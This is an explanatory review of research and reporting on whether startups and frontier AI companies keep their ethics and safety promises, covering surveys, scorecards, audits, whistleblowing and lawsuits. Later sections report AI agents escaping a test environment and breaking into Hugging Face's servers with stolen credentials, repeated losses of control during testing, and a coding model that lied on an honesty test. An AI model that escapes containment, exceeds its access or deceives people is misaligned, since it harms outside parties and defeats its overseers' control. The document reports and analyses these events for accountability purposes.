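If investors value ethical conduct, startups have a financial reason to adopt principles, and perhaps to keep them. To test this, Impink surveyed 4,593 startups, of which 376 (8%) responded. About 59% of respondents had principles, but having them was unrelated to how much funding a startup later raised. Startups that took actions such as dropping data, turning down business or hiring minority programmers did raise more.

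Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of the working paper on this research, reports that almost 80% of the startups had taken at least one action in favour of ethics. Taking one action had little connection with funding, but taking three or more had a significant one. Startups that had discarded data because of their policy were also more successful at raising money.

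This roughly fits Spence's theory of costly signals. The researchers point out that a startup can copy its policy from another firm's website, while investors can at least see whom it has hired.

The same pattern could arise even if investors paid no attention to ethics. A startup with promising technology can afford experts and choose its customers, and it will also raise its next round more easily. A fast-growing startup will hire more programmers, which makes it more likely that at least one is a woman or from a minority. That alone would link such hiring to funding. Experiments can separate these explanations better by randomly varying the descriptions of startups that investors see.

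Even if investors reward costly actions, they may not reward the principles that led to them. A startup that dropped biased data without ever publishing principles might get the same benefit.

### How founders deal with outside pressure

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups, many of them in healthcare or business analytics. They wanted to know how investors, clients and regulators influenced the way founders built and described AI.

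They found an unusual kind of decoupling. A company with decoupled principles normally promises more care than it takes, but these entrepreneurs said they took a good deal of care in private, for instance by choosing their data rigorously or, in one case, having academics check a model. In public they repeated AI hype that they disliked, because investors and clients expected to hear it.

One of them said that outsiders wanted to see an accuracy figure of at least 90%. If a model fell short, the company could switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy. A prediction then counts as correct if the right answer is among the model's five best guesses rather than its three best, so the score goes up although the model has not changed.

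Another entrepreneur had used more varied data so that the company's system would work in more settings. The system then looked less accurate than those of competitors who had used narrower data, and the company lost credibility. This is a problem for the idea that costly actions make good signals. Customers could not see the quality of the data the way an employer can see a diploma. They saw only the lower score.

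Some founders resisted outside pressure. One had refused requests from clients and wanted investors who would accept losing sales over the company's values. Several avoided venture capital, in part because they expected investors to push for hype or fast growth, and some turned to crowdfunding instead. Winecoff and Watkins argue that startups could resist because they had other ways to raise money. Resisting would be harder for a startup with two months of cash and only one interested investor.

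The founders' attitude to regulation depended on whether they agreed with it. Most welcomed privacy rules, although one was avoiding markets with strict rules for now. They were much less happy with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. Some looked for gaps in its rules, and one company gave up AI products that the entrepreneur thought could save lives, partly because approval was so difficult. But another entrepreneur said that customers trusted the agency's approval more than statistics. Such approval might have helped the startup with the varied data, since customers would not have needed to understand the accuracy figures.

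Winecoff and Watkins did not inspect the startups' software, so they could not check whether the work was as rigorous as interviewees said. Interviewees may have overstated its rigour, since it is flattering to say that one's work is better than one's marketing. The study also had only 23 participants, recruited partly through mailing lists and personal contacts, so it cannot show how common this gap between marketing and practice is. The interviews are more useful for explaining how a sincere founder can end up saying one thing and doing another.

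### Newer studies of AI work

The most recent evidence mostly concerns companies of all sizes. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies often found that a company's principles were disconnected from the work of its technical teams. Since 2023, more studies have found formal rules, including mandatory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

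Companies may have improved, but the later studies also involved different people. A company with a dedicated ethics team has more employees who might volunteer for an interview about ethics. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, though this was their impression rather than a measurement of their work.

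More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work, and practitioners in 2024 and 2025 still had trouble turning company policies into everyday engineering. Startups found it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work. People at small firms often knew they should test for bias, but they were under pressure to keep the company alive and had no specialist team to do the testing.

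Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners got more support from management when they could point to a regulation or a customer who had asked for the work. This fits the 2021 GDPR result and suggests that a startup's principles may have most effect when someone outside the company also wants it to follow them.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a survey of product managers, not only at startups, about their use of generative AI. About 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice. Like Impink's similar figure for startups, this sets a low bar, because a single practice is enough to count. Only 43% had taken training in ethics or responsible AI, 38% had asked about the limitations of the data or model, and 30% had tested for bias.

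The 2021 questions also wouldn't cover some choices startups face now. A startup that builds its product on another company's model may have no training data of its own to drop. Deng and colleagues note that developers who use pre-trained models know less about the training data and have less control over it. For such a startup, the costly decisions may be which customers to refuse and how long to test before release.

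### Does reading a code change a decision?

An experiment can separate the effect of principles from differences in who adopts them, but Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies, while 106 used interviews.

An older experiment tested a professional code on software developers in general. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, and saw a short version of that code.

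All participants then read 11 short stories about ethical problems at work, such as how much user data to collect, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups for any story, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out two students who had apparently not spent time on the code.

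One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). The difference is small enough to be chance, and it gives no evidence that the code helped.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around 27 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. A code that led one developer in ten to refuse would be worth having, but the experiment would probably not have detected its effect. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

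The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement about ethics. It is weaker evidence on whether either is better than nothing. A company's own principles might work differently from a professional association's code, because an employee may expect a manager to enforce them. But nobody in the experiment had a deadline or stood to lose a job by refusing, so real decisions may be harder to influence.

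McNamara and colleagues used invented stories partly because people in their pilot interviews seemed uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face. The same discomfort may well affect interviews with startup founders.

Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers where a code of ethics does not. But they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

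## Scorecards built from public evidence

Scorecards rely mainly on documents that companies have published, whereas surveys and interviews rely on what people say about their own employers. Stelling and colleagues used such documents to grade the wording of safety frameworks, but graders can also search them for evidence that companies did what they promised.

### Thirty questions about eight promises

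*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, show that it met the standard.

One indicator covers internal red-teaming, in which a company's staff attack its systems to find their flaws. The companies had promised to do this "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". To earn the point, a company had to distinguish its internal tests from external ones and show that the internal tests covered all three areas. Nvidia did so. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises but scored zero, because nothing it published showed that they covered those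 areas.

Another indicator covers "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". OpenAI earned this point by describing a service it had built to control who can access sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but scored zero because this did not specifically cover the weights.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so scoring the promises evidently took a lot of judgement.

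The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. These figures come from the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper, but its detailed tables give an average of 23% for weights, with 10 companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the tables because, to the scorers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models.

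Companies whose main models do not produce sound or images also got full marks by default for the promise to label such content, which helps explain why that promise had the highest average score, 92%. Palantir earned half of its 14 points in these two ways. It scored 47% on all 30 indicators, but 30% on the 23 that applied to it.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. If so, part of the gap reflects which companies the White House approached first, or which were most ready to sign.

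The signing date may matter little. Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%, which is typical of the later group. The other six early signers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74%. Membership directly earned each of them two points for sharing information, or about seven percentage points, but they outscored the other ten companies by an average of 34 percentage points.

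The promises also may not have covered every model the researchers examined. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any model then available, including GPT-4. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. A company could therefore lose points over a model its promise did not cover.

### What silence reveals

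On a scorecard built from public evidence, a company that kept all ten of its promises but published evidence for only six would score 60%. A rival that kept only six of its ten promises and documented all six would get the same score. A third company that kept five of its ten but published convincing descriptions of eight would score 80%.

The third case is possible because Wang and colleagues used only what companies disclosed, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

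Wang and colleagues reply that disclosure was part of what the companies owed the public, but concede that only the sixth promise, on public reporting, explicitly required it. A company that published nothing on the seven indicators for that promise broke it. Companies averaged 64% on those indicators, and only Anthropic earned all seven points.

For the other 23 indicators, their defence is that the companies made high-profile public pledges and had said they supported transparency. The commitments were also meant to increase public trust, which is hard for companies to do without disclosing what they do. This is a good reason to expect companies to publish more, but a weaker reason to conclude that a company without a published document has broken its promise.

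If a company would want people to know it had kept a promise, its silence is stronger evidence that it hasn't. A bug bounty, for instance, works only if outside researchers know about it. Suppose half of all companies run one and 95% of those advertise it. A company that says nothing has only about a 5% chance of running one.

Companies have more reason to keep quiet about how they catch employees who might steal a model's weights than about bug bounties, since the details could help a thief. If half of companies had a programme to catch such employees but only 20% of those mentioned it, a silent company would still have a 44% chance of having one. A zero on bug bounties and similar schemes is therefore stronger evidence that a company has none than a zero on weights is. Eight companies scored zero on bug bounties and similar schemes, but one of them, Cohere, did have an invitation-only bounty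 and had published too little about it to earn a point.

Security concerns don't justify total secrecy. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and Microsoft described its access controls in general terms. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably disclose similar information without making their models easier to steal.

### The AI Safety Index

Evaluators can ask companies about what they haven't disclosed publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveys companies for its AI Safety Index and combines their answers with public evidence. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

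The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company would keep control of AI more capable than people), governance, and information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence, decide how much weight each indicator deserves, and grade companies in each area from A to F. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C roughly agreed or were deeply divided.

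Each overall letter grade covers a fixed range of scores. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The table gives the scores from the last three editions and shows which companies answered the two most recent surveys.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Both times |
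| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Both times |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Summer 2026 only |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | Winter 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

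Small changes in the Future of Life Institute's grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it a step higher in every area, it would have kept its C+. Between the winter edition and the latest one, two of the eight reviewers also left, one joined, and the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37.

Even large changes in a score are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 in about a year. Its practices may have improved and then worsened, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers had little evidence and judged it differently each time.

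Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it started answering the survey, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after it stopped. The winter edition counted participation as an indicator, so a company could gain credit simply by replying. The rankings also changed for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and found that xAI had published no data on its models' ability to do AI research. Still, a company that does not reply gives reviewers less to credit, so the survey only partly makes up for what companies don't disclose publicly.

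### Who does the grading

The reviewers are volunteers. Five are academics: David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

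Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, an objection that also applies in part to SaferAI's scores. Critics could also object to an indicator in the winter edition that rewarded companies for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, a 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence for now. A careful company's executives might disagree with the letter.

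These leanings probably affect the grades more than the ranking. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, where the reviewers' concerns probably matter most. Averaging only the letter grades in the other five areas would raise Anthropic to about a B-, but the top four companies would stay in the same order and Mistral would still come last.

Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the top three, using fixed criteria rather than a panel of reviewers. This is some evidence that the reviewers' opinions did not produce the ranking. It doesn't show that the three companies are the safest, because both scorecards reward companies that publish a lot.

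### When researchers could measure the results

Researchers who studied the chemical industry had a big advantage over anyone grading AI companies, because American law required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whatever their owners had promised.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

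The codes required companies to run certain programmes but set no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using reports from 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

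Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so a simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treated a smaller spill as an emergency. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated each plant's expected pollution from its industry and number of employees, and measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large paint factory with a small one. They also tested whether members reduced their emissions faster than non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

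Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more for their size and industry than non-members. They also made slower progress relative to other plants in their industry, but this result could no longer be distinguished from chance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That comparison relies on firms that joined or left the programme, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that Responsible Care made members worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

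The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry improved faster after Responsible Care began. Members, however, improved no faster than they had before. One possible explanation is that the programme drew attention to companies that had not joined and pushed them to clean up.

Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found higher emissions at members' plants, after correcting statistically for firms' choice of whether to take part.

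The programme may have worked better for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. This could be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Similarly, AI companies might find it easier to keep promises to protect their model weights than promises to prevent harm to other people.

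Responsible Care members had adopted the codes and filed yearly progress reports. A scorecard based on documents would probably have ranked them above non-members for that reason, but the ranking would have been wrong on emissions.

### Do companies respond to their grades?

The institute hopes that public grades will push companies to meet higher standards. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that most of the companies now answer it, although few were interested at first. But answering a survey requires little of a company, and participation has recently stopped growing, with five companies answering in each of the last two editions.

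There are some signs that companies are responding to the Index. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with sharing more about their whistleblower policies. But neither company's overall score has improved since then, and the summer edition found that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. They might have weakened them further without the Index, but nobody can check, because the institute leaves no similar group of leading developers ungraded.

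Grades may also work indirectly, because a company that ignores a grade might still respond to a campaign that uses it. Wang and colleagues cite research that found Ranking Digital Rights, an older scorecard for technology companies, gave social movements clear and newsworthy information.

The easiest way to raise a score based on disclosure is to disclose more. If Salesforce's 19 exercises covered the right subjects, the company could have earned the point for internal red-teaming by saying so. The public would have learned something useful, but the company's models would have been no safer.

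The chemical industry responded to criticism by changing its procedures. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered King and Lenox's research by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

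Better procedures did not necessarily reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) studied plant emissions after Responsible Care introduced third-party certification in 2005. Emissions were falling at both members' and non-members' plants, but certification had no measurable effect on how fast members' emissions fell relative to non-members'. Members' emissions also remained higher.

### The data a similar test of AI would need

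To repeat King and Lenox's study for AI, researchers would need every company to report the same outcomes, including those that made no commitments. Reporting would have to begin before the commitments did, because otherwise researchers could not tell whether good results predated them.

Hiring software might be the best place to start. The field has many startups, and only some have made commitments on fairness. A regulator could require each one to report how often its software selects men and women from comparable groups of applicants. Researchers could then see whether the gap between the two rates narrowed more at companies that adopted a fairness pledge, although they would still have to account for companies choosing whether to adopt one.

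For chatbots, researchers could count serious incidents, such as cases where a model gave someone usable help with a crime. They would need to adjust for size, as King and Lenox did with employees. A company with 400 incidents and 800 million users has 0.5 incidents per million users, while one with five incidents and a million users has a rate ten times as high. They would also need to weight incidents by severity, but there is no agreed way to compare a leaked address with help in planning an attack.

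Incident reports are also biased, because the companies that look hardest for incidents will find the most. Outsiders could reduce this bias by running the same tests on every company's models, such as measuring how many hours a skilled tester needs to get past the safeguards. King and Lenox thought that effective self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and such tests would be one way to inform them.

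These methods would work less well for the largest risks. King and Lenox studied emissions partly because serious accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. AI catastrophes would be even rarer, so researchers would have to count warning signs, such as stolen model weights or models that escaped from a test environment. They would also have only about a dozen frontier developers to compare, most of which have already made similar promises.

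## Audits, insiders and legal investigations

People outside an AI company rarely see the test logs, internal messages and meeting notes that would show whether it kept its promises. Outside reviewers, employees and government investigators can see some of them.

| | Outside reviewers | Employees | Government investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they get access | The company invites them and largely decides what to show | Through their jobs | By request or subpoena |
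| Who pays | Usually the company, though some nonprofits refuse its money | The company, which also employs them | Taxpayers |
| What the public sees | Often a report, sometimes with parts removed | Usually nothing, unless someone speaks out | Little before a lawsuit or settlement |
| What follows a bad finding | The company decides, unless a law or contract says otherwise | The company may fix the problem, ignore it or punish the employee | Possibly a fine or court order |

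### Outside reviewers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its use keep the risk low enough. For example, a company that promises to test its models every six months and does so would pass a compliance review of that promise, but it could fail an adequacy review if a model could become dangerous between tests.

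The yearly checks that Anthropic and G42 have promised are compliance reviews. METR's 2025 review of a pilot report by Anthropic was closer to an adequacy review. In the report, Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with this conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. The review is more reassuring than Anthropic's word alone, but it covered one report on one kind of risk, not Anthropic's compliance with its whole policy.

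In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. A reviewer who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much this incentive can matter.

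Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

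AI companies could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the reviewers. But a regulator could punish the plants in Gujarat for a bad reading, while a reviewer invited by an AI company usually has no such regulator to turn to. There is also no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

### Employees who report problems

Employees may know about problems that a company would never think, or want, to show a reviewer. According to GovAI, Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its policy. Such reports can help a company catch a mistake early, but the company still decides how to respond.

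SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, also lets some employees report concerns to the government. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The law bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports, and from retaliating against employees who make them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

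SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is quite limited. A sales employee who found a safety problem would probably not qualify, although an older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to public bodies. An employee who sues under SB 53 can win only an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. A court might therefore order the company to stop retaliating but not to compensate the employee for damage to their career.

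Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that the summaries will anonymise and combine the reports, so readers may not be able to tell which company a report concerned.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, though his shares made up, he said, about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. SB 53 might not stop a company from using similar terms to prevent public criticism, because it protects people who report to managers and authorities, not those who talk to journalists.

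### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

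Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Chan reports that OpenAI responded that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

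Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the company's confidentiality rules. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information even from trusted reviewers, such as details of unfixed security flaws. But a company could also use a broad confidentiality rule to get rid of employees who were too candid.

SB 53 may not have helped the researchers, even if they were among the employees it covers. METR is neither a public authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so telling it about a problem may not count as a protected report. This gap is a problem because outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them what to look for.

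The researchers feared that what OpenAI had said internally and publicly about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI let METR and three other organisations begin work inside the company in November, so it had not given up on outside review. It is much harder to find out whether its staff now speak to those reviewers as freely as before.

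### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework, but it must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law firm O'Melveny explains that large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Officials should therefore see some evidence that the public does not.

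New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws may not last, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

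The EU relies less on companies' promises. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order safety measures and restrict a model's sale in Europe. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company under scrutiny offers to take certain safety measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

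The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses whose claims are likely to mislead consumers about something important, and it does not need an AI-specific law to do so. For example, if a company advertises that outsiders test all its models, the FTC can demand the test records.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency could use the companies' documents to compare what they told customers with what their employees knew. It also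 planned to make executives testify. A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found a violation, and the companies may never face charges.

Governments can also bargain for promises. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure without opposition from California's attorney general, who negotiated concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical report by campaigners, accepts that this met the requirement but objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

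### Allegations that companies broke their own rules

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not added them.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

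The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Even if OpenAI's reading of the rule was right, the company had explained it only in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

The group has made similar allegations against other companies, and Gallagher sets out several on its behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The exact limit made the problem easy to spot, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have used it to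 fine the company.

Google's case is harder to judge. The company had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, but only someone with access to Google's records could confirm it.

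California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, draws on evidence that outsiders could not have collected. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

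According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A scorecard based on public documents could not have reliably counted these incidents.

Even legal investigators may struggle to get the details. California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). As of early December 2026, the allegations remain unproven.

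The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Part of the reason may be that the unfair competition law can bring larger total penalties. It allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. Counted that way, the maximum would be $250 million if OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

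### Do penalties make companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company may protect itself by writing weaker ones. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this in its separate compliance document, which it published just before SB 53 took effect. The document defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, does not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

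Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy soon after SB 53 took effect, but fear of the law is a poor explanation because the company had already put its legal obligations in a different document. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, attributed the change to the "enormous" pressure the old policy had put on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding them could have forced a costly slowdown.

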